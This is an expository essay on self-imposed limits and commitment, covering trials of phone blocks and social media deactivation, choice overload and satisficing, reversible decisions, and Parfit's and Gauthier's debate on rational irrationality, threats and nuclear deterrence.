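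Participants knew the study was about phones and well-being, and 83% were strongly motivated to cut down, so their expectations could have influenced their answers. The late group reported fewer lapses of attention before it had blocked anything, although its test scores had not improved. The researchers also texted people four times a week to ask how they felt, on a scale from 1 to 10. In the first two weeks, the early group averaged 6.62 and the late group 6.02. In the next two weeks, when only the late group was supposed to be blocking, the early group was still ahead, by 6.76 to 6.30. Castelo and colleagues interpret this as a lasting benefit, but the early group may have been happier from the start.

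The trial also doesn't quite show that people gain by choosing a block. Everyone had volunteered, but the researchers decided when each person would start and how strict the block would be. Left to themselves, most people would probably choose a milder block, and many would choose none. The results are good evidence that people who want to use their phones less, and who install a block, feel better for a few weeks. Someone deciding whether to try one still has to predict whether she will go through with it, since 201 of these volunteers did not.

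### Limits people set themselves

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied phone limits that people chose for themselves. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and gave a random subset a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so in most cases people could not lift a limit on impulse. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits to the end of the experiment. On average, people given the tool spent 22 minutes a day less (16%) on social media, web browsers and YouTube, and were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. This is firmer evidence of demand for limits than a single decision to sign a gym contract, because people could have removed their limits on any day for twelve weeks.

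The effect on well-being was much less clear. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimated it at 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment also paid some people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They cut 56 minutes a day, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of that came from better concentration, with no reliable change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

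Paying people to leave a platform has similarly small effects. In an earlier experiment, four weeks without Facebook raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered some users $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that both groups would think of themselves as taking part in a study of leaving. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

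These results may differ from those of the phone block partly because people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. A block on the whole phone prevents this, at least on that device. Part of the difference may also come from the design of the phone study by Castelo and colleagues, which had a small, unusually motivated sample and a comparison group that knew it was waiting for the treatment.

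Several smaller trials have found no benefit. Maerevoet, Van de Casteele and colleagues (2025), in *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep*, limited 35 Flemish students to 30 minutes of social media a day for two weeks, and they did no better than 32 students without a limit. Brockmeier, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, tested an app that interrupts people when they exceed limits they set themselves. Well-being and stress did not change significantly more among its 35 users than among 35 controls, even though one of the researchers worked for the app's maker. But with about 35 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores will usually miss a benefit of less than about half a standard deviation. Reliably detecting a benefit of 0.09 standard deviations takes around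 2,000 people in each group.

Taken together, meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, suggest a small average benefit, perhaps larger for symptoms of depression. Maerevoet and colleagues cite one by Ferguson that covers 27 experiments and finds an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant and is almost the same as the estimate from the four-week Facebook experiment. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten randomized trials with 1,491 participants and found a larger effect on depression, of 0.25, with a margin of error from 0.10 to 0.41.

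A milder limit can work better than a stricter one. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which people either gave up their phones for a week or used them an hour less each day. Four months later, the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. Cutting phone use may also strain the body, even when people feel better. In *The influence of smartphone reduction on heart rate variability*, Dale, Haider and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial in which Austrian students cut their phone use to two hours a day and reported less stress. Among the 45 students with usable heart data, the variation in time between heartbeats fell, which usually indicates more stress. It was lowest in those who craved their phones most or slept badly, so the researchers suspect something like withdrawal.

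### When everyone else stays

In all these trials, people reduced their use while most of their friends carried on. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students who used TikTok how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, depending on whether others left too. The average was $55 if other students stayed, and $39 if the researchers had also asked all the other participating students at their university to leave for pay. Users would on average pay $24 to have every participating student's account deactivated, including their own. For Instagram, the three figures were $47, $37 and a payment of $6.

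The answers could have real consequences, because the researchers had promised to carry out one of the campus-wide deactivations if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students. By this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

To see how this can be, treat the TikTok averages as the values of a single student, and count a campus where nobody uses TikTok as zero:

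| | Others stay on TikTok | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | −$24 | $39 |
| She leaves | −$79 | $0 |

If the others stay, leaving costs her $55. If they leave, staying is still worth $39 more to her than leaving. So she stays whatever they do, and if everyone is like her, each ends up at −$24 instead of zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off when they all make it. She would be better off if everyone's account were locked, but worse off if only hers were. A promise among the students to leave would not be enough, since each would gain by breaking it.

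This can happen without present bias, to a student with perfect self-control and accurate beliefs. The assumption that an added option changes nothing else is false here. A student who doesn't want TikTok can decline it, but other people's use has lowered the value of staying off from zero to −$79, so she is still worse off than if TikTok didn't exist.

When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished did not exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out. By contrast, students valued map apps even when the alternative was for everyone to lose them, which makes it less likely that the result came from how the questions were asked or from a general dislike of technology. People without accounts seem to suffer as well. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report that the average payment to shut down TikTok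 on campus rises from $24 to $43 when non-users are included.

The dollar figures may not hold for students in general. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to join a deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who were willing.

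Students want $55 to stay off TikTok, yet in the trials, people who stayed off Facebook or Instagram reported feeling slightly better. Students may value things that a mood survey doesn't measure, such as hearing about parties, or they may overestimate how much they would miss. Castelo and colleagues found that people with the most fear of missing out gained the most from the phone block, although these people could still call, text and use a laptop. If the fear is exaggerated, false beliefs are part of the trap, and more accurate ones would make the apps easier to stay off.

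Testing the collective case directly requires taking whole groups of friends offline together. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity* (2026) describes a trial that will reduce screen use in entire peer groups of young people, because restricting individuals may not reveal what a reduction across society would do.

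## Fewer options and irreversible choices: the jam and photograph experiments

A savings lock helps by removing a tempting option, and students might gain from a campus without TikTok because other people's use of it harms them. Some psychologists have argued that having many options can itself leave people worse off, even when none of the options tempts them and nobody else is involved. They call this choice overload.

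The best-known evidence comes from a study published in 2000, in which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 24 exotic jams or 6. Everyone who stopped received a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand. Of the shoppers who passed the large display, 60% stopped, compared with 40% for the small one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the large display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the small one. Extra browsers who never meant to buy anything may explain part of this difference, but not all of it, because about 12 in every 100 passers-by bought jam when there were 6 kinds and only 2 in 100 when there were 24.

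Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose a chocolate from a selection of 6 or 30. Those who chose from 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 among those who chose from 6. When the researchers offered a box of chocolates instead of money for taking part, 12% of those who had chosen from 30 accepted, compared with 48% of those who had chosen from 6.

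These results are odd because having more options can't leave an ideal agent worse off, and even an ordinary shopper who finds 24 jams too many seems able to look at six and ignore the rest.

### An average effect near zero

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 participants, who chose among things like wines, phones, holidays and charities. The small sets had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. The average effect of the larger set on satisfaction, or on whether people chose anything, was virtually zero. Scheibehenne had also tried to repeat the original experiments with jams in an upscale German supermarket, and Greifeneder with exotic chocolates in a laboratory. Neither found any harm from the larger selection. When shops have cut their ranges, sales have sometimes risen, but in many cases they fell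 or stayed the same.

An average effect of zero could mean that the number of options never matters, or that extra options help in some situations and hurt in others. The results varied a good deal between experiments, which suggests the latter. But Scheibehenne and colleagues found no conditions that were sufficient to produce overload, only some that seemed necessary. One of these was the lack of a prior preference, since people who already know what they like tend to do better with a larger selection.

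Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, found more support for choice overload by taking four conditions into account. They found that a large selection is more likely to cause trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the task is difficult (because time is short, for instance), when people are unsure what they want, and when they want to decide with little effort. Once the researchers allowed for these conditions, the overall effect was statistically significant. This is compatible with the average near zero in the earlier analysis, since an effect that depends on conditions can disappear in an average across them. However, Chernev and colleagues drew the conditions from the same research they analysed, so experiments designed in advance around the four conditions would be a better test.

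Newer experiments have had mixed results. UCLA Anderson Review describes a large field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, that found evidence of choice overload among real shoppers. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* reports an experiment that recorded people's gaze and brain activity. Making the task easier did not reduce overload, apparently because people used the help to save effort rather than to choose better. By contrast, *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions* describes an experiment that offered people 1, 4 or 16 mental health exercises. People offered 4 or 16 were more likely to do an exercise, and more satisfied with their decision, than people offered only one.

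### Too little choice

To find out how common choice overload is outside experiments, Iyengar and other researchers later asked 7,436 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States how many options they had, and how many they would ideally like, when choosing soft drinks, cars, homes, doctors, jobs and education. Their article in Behavioral Scientist, *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem*, reports that people had fewer options than they wanted 51% of the time, the number they wanted 35% of the time, and too many 14% of the time. The academic paper, *Choice deprivation choice overload and satisfaction choices across six nations*, adds that people commonly reported overload only in the United States, where most of the research on it had taken place.

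Having too few options was also associated with a larger drop in satisfaction than having too many. This doesn't show that the shortage itself caused the dissatisfaction. Someone with two bad doctors nearby may say she wants more doctors to choose from when she needs a good one. People may also ask for more options than they would enjoy having. But the survey makes it hard to argue that most people would be better off with less choice.

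### Taking the first option that is good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often set a standard, examine options one at a time, and take the first that meets it. He called this satisficing, and contrasted it with maximising, which means looking for the best option.

Suppose that a shopper faces options whose values to her are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that inspecting each one takes time and effort that she values at 2. If she inspects *n* options and takes the best, it will be worth 100*n*/(*n* + 1) on average. With 24 options, the best is worth 96, but subtracting 48 for inspecting them leaves a net gain of 48. She would do equally well with only one option, worth 50 on average, minus 2 for inspecting it. Her net gain is highest with 6 options, where the best is worth about 86 and subtracting 12 leaves about 74.

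Now suppose she takes the first option worth more than 80. One option in five is that good, so she inspects five on average and loses 10 in doing so. The one she takes will be worth between 80 and 100, or 90 on average, so she is left with 80. This assumes she never runs out of options, but with 24 there is only about a 0.5% chance that none exceeds 80. If that happens, she can go back to the best she has seen.

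| Average result after the cost of looking | 6 options | 24 options |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects everything and takes the best | 74 | 48 |
| Takes the first option above 80 | 77 | 80 |

The extra 18 options hurt only the person who feels obliged to compare them all. The person who stops at the first good option does slightly better with the larger set, because she is less likely to run out of options before finding one.

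The second shopper ends up with a worse item, worth 90 rather than 96, but a standard of 80 gives her the highest expected utility. If the best option she has seen is worth 80, the next has a one-in-five chance of beating it, by 10 on average, so the expected gain from another look is 2, exactly the utility she loses by looking. If the best she has seen is worth 70, the expected gain is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, and she should go on. If it is worth 90, the expected gain is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and she should stop. Satisficing with the right standard is therefore instrumentally rational.

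Simon did not think people work out their standards this way, because they usually lack the information to do so. The shopper in the example knows how good the options can be, but someone who has never tasted exotic jam before doesn't know whether the one she is trying is a 50 or an 80, so she can't tell when to stop. If looking further seems to take too much time or effort, she may sensibly leave without buying anything. This may be why overload seems to occur mainly among people who are unsure what they want.

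### Maximisers

In 2002 the psychologist Barry Schwartz and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures how much people try to find the best option. According to *Tyranny of choice*, which summarizes the research since then, high scorers (maximisers) feel more regret than low scorers (satisficers), are less satisfied with their decisions, and are generally less happy, less optimistic and more depressed.

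In a 2006 study, Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Schwartz followed American students through their search for a first job. Students who scored high on maximising found jobs with starting salaries about 20% higher than the others. Yet they were less satisfied with the jobs they got and felt worse throughout the search, much like the shopper who inspects all 24 options and gets the best item but ends up worse off.

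The study doesn't show that looking for the best job made anyone unhappy, because nobody assigned students to maximise. Anxious students may both send out more applications and feel worse about the results. Students who expect a high salary may also be harder to please. If the maximisers wanted money rather than a pleasant few months, they succeeded.

Later work has also raised doubts about the questionnaire, which mixes three traits that a person can have separately. "I never settle for second best" is about high standards, an item on flicking through television channels while trying to watch a programme is about searching through alternatives, and other items are about finding decisions difficult. In 2008 Dalia Diab and colleagues tested a new scale that measures only the aim of getting the best, and found that people who scored high on it were no less satisfied with their lives. Other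 researchers have split the original scale into parts and found that difficulty in deciding, and to a lesser extent constant searching, account for most of the link with unhappiness. Wanting the best therefore seems fairly harmless for people who can make up their minds.

### The print that could not be exchanged

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) tested whether having the option to change one's mind after a choice makes people happier. They taught 64 Harvard students to develop photographs. Each student took 12 pictures of things that mattered to them at the university, made large prints of two, and had to give one up, supposedly for the files of a teaching project in England. The experimenter told some students they could swap the prints within the next few days and told the others the choice was final.

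Several days later, students who could not swap had come to prefer the print they kept more strongly than students who could. Only one student had asked to swap, and the researchers left that student out of the results. They asked another group to predict their feelings instead, and this group expected that being able to swap would make no difference.

The experiment included only 25 students, and a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. Students who knew that their choice was final may also have chosen more carefully, and so ended up with a print they liked better. To address this problem, Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment in which students ranked nine art posters, chose between their third and fourth favourites to take home, and learnt only afterwards whether they could exchange the poster. Fifteen minutes later, those who could not exchange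 it ranked it on average 0.7 of a place higher than before, while the others had hardly changed their ranking. This comparison included only 29 students, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

Careless first rankings can't easily explain why only one group's ranking rose. Chance decided which students could exchange their posters, so careless rankings should be equally common in both groups. Such rankings could produce a rise because a person who takes home a poster she had ranked fourth probably liked it more than her ranking showed. *Does choice change preferences* lists unreliable measures of preference among the common faults of research on whether choosing something makes people like it.

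Gilbert and Ebert then described the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather take part in. About two-thirds chose the version with exchanges, in which people ended up liking their posters less.

Gilbert and Ebert argue that people try to change what they dislike, and begin to see its good side only when they can't. A student who can still swap her print has a reason to look for its faults, but once the other print is on its way to England, she has good reason to notice what she likes about the one on her wall. In their view, people don't foresee this because they think that how much they will enjoy a thing depends only on the thing itself.

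### Later tests

In 2015 Rebecca Shiner repeated the poster experiment and gave the students a questionnaire measuring their tendency to maximise. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset* reports that satisficers were more satisfied when the choice was final, as students had been in the original experiment, but maximisers were more satisfied when they could reverse it. Most people again preferred to be able to change their minds, although some of the most extreme maximisers wanted a final choice to spare themselves the anxiety.

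The 2016 review *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* states that studies have "unequivocally" found less satisfaction and more regret after reversible decisions. "Unequivocally" is too strong, because Shiner's maximisers are an exception, but several other experiments agree with the original. In *Reversibility*, Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020) found lower satisfaction with reversible decisions when people were choosing on quality.

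In *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2022), 130 graduate students in Shanghai imagined hiring a manager and picked one of three CVs. Those who could revise their choice became less satisfied with it, though only three of them changed it. Whether the choice was final accounted for almost half of the variation in how satisfaction changed, compared with about a seventh in the poster experiment. Such a large effect is surprising for an imaginary task. The experimenters had told the students who could revise that their decision was only preliminary and that they had unlimited time to reconsider, which may have hinted that something was wrong with their choice.

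### Comparing, regretting and adjusting

People in both the jam and the photograph experiments seemed to do better with fewer possibilities, but the reasons may be quite different.

Comparing options takes effort mostly before the choice, and the effort grows with the length of the list. This may well explain why shoppers left the large jam stall without buying, but it explains the photograph results poorly, since every student chose between the same number of prints. The students who could swap might have spent more effort by continuing to compare the two prints, but they reported thinking about them no more than the other students did. *Keeping one's options open* reports, though, that reversible decisions stay on people's minds and take up working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time, so people may go on comparing without noticing it. When effort is the problem,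 a good stopping rule solves it without removing any options.

Regret depends on what a person has turned down. The psychologist Geir Kirkebøen told Science Norway that someone who picks a bottle of wine from a selection of 100 will tend to like it less than if she had picked the same bottle from 3, because she has 99 rejected bottles to wonder about instead of two. This could happen even if she chose quickly, and making the choice final might not help, since she could still wonder. Li and colleagues found that students who could revise their hiring decision thought more about how things might have gone with another candidate and expected more regret, and that this statistically accounted for part of their lower satisfaction. But the students answered all these questions in one session, so their dissatisfaction could have caused the doubts.

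Gilbert and Ebert propose a process of adjustment that depends on whether the choice is final, not on how many options there were. Their poster experiment supports adjustment better than regret, because liking changed among the students who had to keep their posters and stayed about the same among those who could exchange them. In the hiring experiment, satisfaction fell among people who could still change their minds, which looks more like regret.

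One result of the photograph experiment doesn't fit neatly with the idea that people adjust by coming to like whatever they can't change. The offer to swap expired after five days, and from then on every student was stuck with one print. Students who had been free to swap should then have come to like their prints as much as the others did, but about a week later they still liked them less. Gilbert and Ebert attribute this to a lasting impression left by the days of looking for faults, but with so few students, they could easily have missed a partial recovery.

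A student who adjusts to her photograph by simply enjoying it more has made no mistake. But if she wrongly comes to believe that it is better composed than the one she gave up, some of her pleasure comes from a false belief. The experiments measured only what people liked, so they can't show which of these happened.

The students who wanted to be able to exchange their posters do seem to have falsely believed that the option would not affect how much they liked the poster, and that belief could leave them worse off. A more accurate belief would sometimes, but not always, lead people to give up the right to change their minds. Suppose a buyer will enjoy a jacket 2 units more if she can't return it, and there is a 5% chance that it will turn out to be a mistake. If the mistake would make her 20 units worse off, the right to return the jacket saves her 1 unit on average, and she is better off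 without it. If she is choosing a house and a mistake would make her 100 units worse off, the right to back out is worth 5 units, and she should keep it. Gilbert and Ebert make the same exception for homes, jobs and marriages that people have to choose without knowing much about them.

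## Making oneself irrational to defeat a robber's threat

Giving up the right to return a jacket changes how the buyer feels about it, but giving up an option can also change what other people do. A person may then even be better off becoming irrational for a while. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* discusses a case from Parfit's earlier book *Reasons and Persons*. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. Opening it may not save them, because the robber might still kill the whole family to get rid of the witnesses. The man takes a drug that makes him insane for a short time, and begs the robber to kill the children because he loves them. The robber can see that threats no longer work on the man and that he can't call the police in this state, so the robber gives up and runs away.

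### Why the threat loses its point

We can illustrate how the drug helps with made-up numbers. Suppose that losing the gold is worth −10 to the man and losing his family is worth −100, and that there is a one-in-five chance that the robber will kill them even if he gets the gold. Opening the safe then has an expected value of −10 − 20 = −30 for the man. The gold is worth 10 to the robber, and murder without the gold is worth −5 to him, because he would risk a longer sentence for nothing. Taking the drug is worth −2 to the man, because he will do some damage while he is insane.

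| | Robber carries on with the threat | Robber leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Man stays sane, and would give in | Man −30, robber +10 | Man 0, robber 0 |
| Man takes the drug | Man −102, robber −5 | Man −2, robber 0 |

If the man stays sane, the robber does better by carrying on, and the man ends up at −30. If he takes the drug, the robber does better by leaving, and the man ends up at −2.

For any given choice by the robber, the man is worse off with the drug than without it. He gains only because the robber's choice depends on whether the man has taken it. The guarantee that extra options never hurt doesn't apply here, because it holds only when nobody else reacts to those options.

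The robber may be spiteful or may not believe in the drug, so he might not react as the man hopes. If the man thinks there is a chance *p* that the robber will carry on regardless, the drug is worth −2 − 100*p* to him, which is better than −30 only if *p* is below 28%.

A reader of *Rational Irrationality* (2005), a blog post about the case, asked why a madman wouldn't open the safe for no reason. He might, so the drug has to make him irrational in the right way, by breaking the link between what he wants and what he does under threat. Pretending to be mad would be better still if it worked, since it would save him the 2. Parfit assumes the robber could tell the difference, perhaps because the drug gives people a characteristic look in the eyes.

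### Commitments that other people can see

Parfit calls this Schelling's Case, after the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling mentions drugging one's brain as a way to escape extortion. A victim could also move somewhere remote, get a court to freeze his assets, or break the hand he uses to sign cheques. In each case he can no longer do what the extortionist wants, so threatening him is pointless.

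An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, so the enemy can't hope to frighten it into retreating. This is a strategic commitment, one that works by changing what someone else expects and does. Unlike a savings lock, which works even if nobody else knows about it, burning the bridges can influence the enemy only if the enemy finds out. Otherwise the army gives up its retreat without this benefit.

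The same tactic works in bargaining. In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. If he announces that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would still gain by paying $17,000. So the buyer makes a legally binding bet of $5,000 with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 for the house would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. A seller who sees the contract knows he must take $16,000 or lose the sale. However, the seller could defeat the tactic by paying the third person a small sum to cancel the bet.

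Cutting off communication can work too, since a kidnapper has little hope of a ransom if he can't reach the family. But the person being threatened has to be out of reach before the person making the threat commits to it. If a man has already bound himself to blow up a dam unless the mayor pays him by noon, the mayor gains nothing by cutting the phone line at eleven.

Laws sometimes remove an option from everyone at once. With a secret ballot, voters can't prove how they voted, so anyone who threatens them can't check whether they obeyed. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. This made pirates less likely to collect tribute, though the law can look cruel to their victims.

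Schelling offers these cases as illustrations and doesn't measure how often such commitments benefit the people who make them. He also admits that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using the tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident.

### Why it pays to be trustworthy

People can also gain by committing themselves to help others. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers who would both do better by harvesting together. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's will be ready in two weeks. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so his local reputation no longer matters to him. In a version with numbers, harvesting alone is worth 5 to him, exchanging help 8, and getting help without returning it 10.

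Once the neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping her. If he always does whatever is best for him from then on, he will break his promise. She foresees this and refuses to help, so he gets 5. If he were a man who kept his word, and she knew it, he would get 8.

The farmer would do better still by seeming trustworthy and then cheating. Gauthier answered in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often tell what they really intend. Suppose the neighbour always recognizes an honest man and sees through 40% of liars. A liar then averages 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8, the same as an honest man. If she catches more than 40%, the honest man does better. Gauthier later gave up the claim that people can't deceive one another, but Parfit thinks his argument needs it. If the farmer could get away with lying, it is hard to see how being sincere would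 raise his payoff.

Gauthier argued from the benefits of being trustworthy that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that benefits the person who has it. On the standard view, by contrast, an act is rational if it is the best means to the person's ends at the time of acting. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, outlines how Gauthier's view leads to morality. It is rational to become disposed to act morally towards people with the same disposition, because this brings the most utility one can get from dealing with them. Once a person has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. The farmer should therefore help with his neighbour's harvest, even though he would do better to leave for Florida.

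Parfit accepts that it may be rational to become trustworthy, just as it is rational to take the drug, but he denies that this makes the resulting acts rational.

### The bomb and the coconut

Gauthier's principle is harder to state precisely than it looks. In its original form, it holds that if people acquire a disposition because they reasonably believe it will make their lives go better, it is rational for them to act on that disposition. Parfit (1984) tests this with a story about two people on a desert island, neither of whom can hide his thoughts. One has a bomb and has become a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats, however bad the results are for him. He makes the other man his slave by threatening to blow up the island.

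The slave can escape by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores every threat, whatever the cost. The man with the bomb would then have no reason to threaten him, since he would have to carry out the threat and die. The slave makes the change, and it frees him. Then, by bad luck, the man with the bomb briefly forgets about the change and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave ignores the threat, and both die.

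The man had an excellent reason to become a threat-ignorer, so on Gauthier's principle it was rational for him to refuse. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. Parfit thinks it is plainly irrational to keep a coconut when you know that keeping it will be disastrous for you and better for no one. The man was rational to acquire a disposition that later made him act irrationally, which Parfit calls "rational irrationality".

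Gauthier then revised the principle so that people need not keep a disposition if acquiring it turns out to have made their lives go worse, as it did for the man with the coconut. In Parfit's new version of the story, becoming a threat-ignorer once saved the man's life, perhaps because he would otherwise have obeyed an order that killed him. Rescuers have now landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. The disposition has still made his life go better on the whole, since he would have died without it. The revised principle therefore implies that it is rational for him to refuse and die in sight of his rescuers. Being faithful to a promise makes some sense, but Parfit sees no reason for a man to be faithful to a disposition merely because it was once useful.

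Gauthier could avoid both results by requiring that the disposition be beneficial at the time of acting, but this would undermine his argument about promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they are making an agreement, because others are then deciding whether to rely on them. If the neighbour has already helped, and the farmer can break his promise quickly and in secret, the farmer would then be better off without the disposition, so the revised principle implies that he may cheat. It would support keeping the promise only if the farmer were negotiating another agreement at the time.

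Gauthier might say that a truly trustworthy man can't bring himself to break his word, so it can't be true that he ought to break it. Parfit replies that the same excuse would apply to the man with the coconut. If he can't make himself hand it over, we may criticize him less, but keeping it is still irrational.

Even the last version of Gauthier's view faces a problem in the robber case. While the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier argued that these acts are rational on any view, because they convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. Gauthier must still call the burning rational, because it results from a disposition that benefits the man at the time.

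### A useful belief about rationality

Gauthier also argues that people do better if they accept his view. The farmer can't sincerely promise to help his neighbour if he thinks helping her will be irrational and expects to act rationally when the time comes. If he believed Gauthier, he could make the promise and get her help.

Parfit allows that the belief might be useful. He suggests that, if nobody could deceive anyone else, it might be worth paying a hypnotist to make one believe that it is rational to keep costly promises. The hypnotist would also have to make one forget the session, because people can't easily keep a belief they remember acquiring only for its benefits. But the belief's usefulness would not show that it was true.

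In his original argument, Gauthier reasoned that people would be better off believing his theory, so the standard theory implies that they should believe it. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected, in a letter to Parfit, that this can't support Gauthier's theory. The two theories are incompatible, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies people should believe.

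A defender of Gauthier could escape this dilemma by applying the two theories to different kinds of choices. The standard theory might be right for choices that a person makes alone, including the choice of what sort of person to become, and Gauthier's might be right for dealings with others. The theories would then not contradict each other, but the defender would still have to explain why the benefits of having a disposition make it rational to act on it.

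Gauthier later dropped the appeal to the standard theory and argued directly that his view is the better one to hold. Parfit replies that this confuses practical reasons for a belief with epistemic reasons. Suppose a demon rewards people for believing that only someone called Bertie who is wearing a pink bow tie can act rationally. The reward is a practical reason to acquire the belief, if benefits can be reasons for belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is true. Gauthier agreed that such a demon could make it worth holding false beliefs about rationality. One person might also benefit from believing a theory and another from believing its opposite, but the two theories can't both be true.

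In his 1994 paper, Gauthier argues that acts have no standard comparable to truth for beliefs. Whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how anyone came to hold it, so a way of forming beliefs can be useful and still lead people away from the truth. He reasons that people deliberate to make their lives go well, so the rational way to deliberate is whichever way makes their lives go best, and a rational act is one that this way of deliberating would select. On this account, the farmer who returns his neighbour's help is acting rationally.

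Gauthier also thinks the fact that being rational can be a curse counts against the standard theory. Parfit disagrees, because a demon could also reward crazy reasoning without making it good reasoning. The robber case favours Parfit, since very few people would call it rational for a man to burn his manuscripts because he wants to keep them. The harvest case is more awkward for him. The farmer has no drug or hypnotist, and if he fully understands and accepts the standard theory, he harvests alone and gets 5 instead of the 8 he could have had.

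### Nuclear deterrence and threats that fail

The same dispute arose over nuclear weapons. Kroon (1996) explains in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* that strategists in the 1950s accepted that a full-scale nuclear war would be suicidal, but thought it could be rational to threaten one to prevent an attack. Suppose a country would lose 100 units in an attack and another 20 if it retaliated, and retaliating would undo none of the damage. If a sincere threat to retaliate cuts the chance of an attack from 10% to 1%, the expected loss falls from 10 units to 1.2. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating only raises the loss from 100 units to 120.

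In the 1980s Gauthier argued that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. David Lewis accepted that the intention could be rational but denied that retaliation would be. Gregory Kavka thought that forming the intention could be both prudent and right, yet impossible for anyone fully rational and good, because such a person would know that retaliation was senseless. Kroon argues instead that a rational person can form the intention while knowing that it would be irrational to carry it out.

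Gauthier argued that people who accept a policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy doesn't require the acts. The intention to retaliate deters the enemy, and if deterrence succeeds, nobody retaliates. With promises, people do have to expect to perform the costly act, but the act is still only a side effect of the disposition that brings the benefit.

By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about deterrence, and thought it rational to honour a commitment only if doing so leaves a person better off than if he had never made it. To see how this separates promises from threats, suppose that the farmer and his neighbour share a lane to the main road, and her farm is further along it. She wants to stop helping with repairs, since he needs the lane anyway and will mend it alone if he has to. He threatens to let it fall apart if she stops, but she ignores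 the threat. Suppose shared repairs are worth 10 to him, doing them alone is worth 6, and having no usable lane is worth 0.

| | He had made no commitment | He carries it out | He does not carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to return help with the harvest | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Threat to abandon the lane | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Returning the neighbour's help leaves him with 8 instead of 5, so it is rational even though he could get 10 by cheating. Abandoning the lane leaves him with 0 instead of 6, so it is irrational. If he is rational and knows this in advance, he can't sincerely make the threat. Someone has to keep a promise like the farmer's after it has already brought him what he wanted, but he has to carry out a threat only when it has failed.

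This test also rules out some valuable promises. Suppose helping the neighbour in return has an 80% chance of leaving the farmer with 8 and a 20% chance of leaving him with 0. The exchange is worth 6.4 to him on average, which is better than harvesting alone. But if he is unlucky, he will break his promise, because keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had never made it. The neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if she harvests alone. Since he will help her only 80% of the time, she can expect 8 from the exchange, so she refuses.

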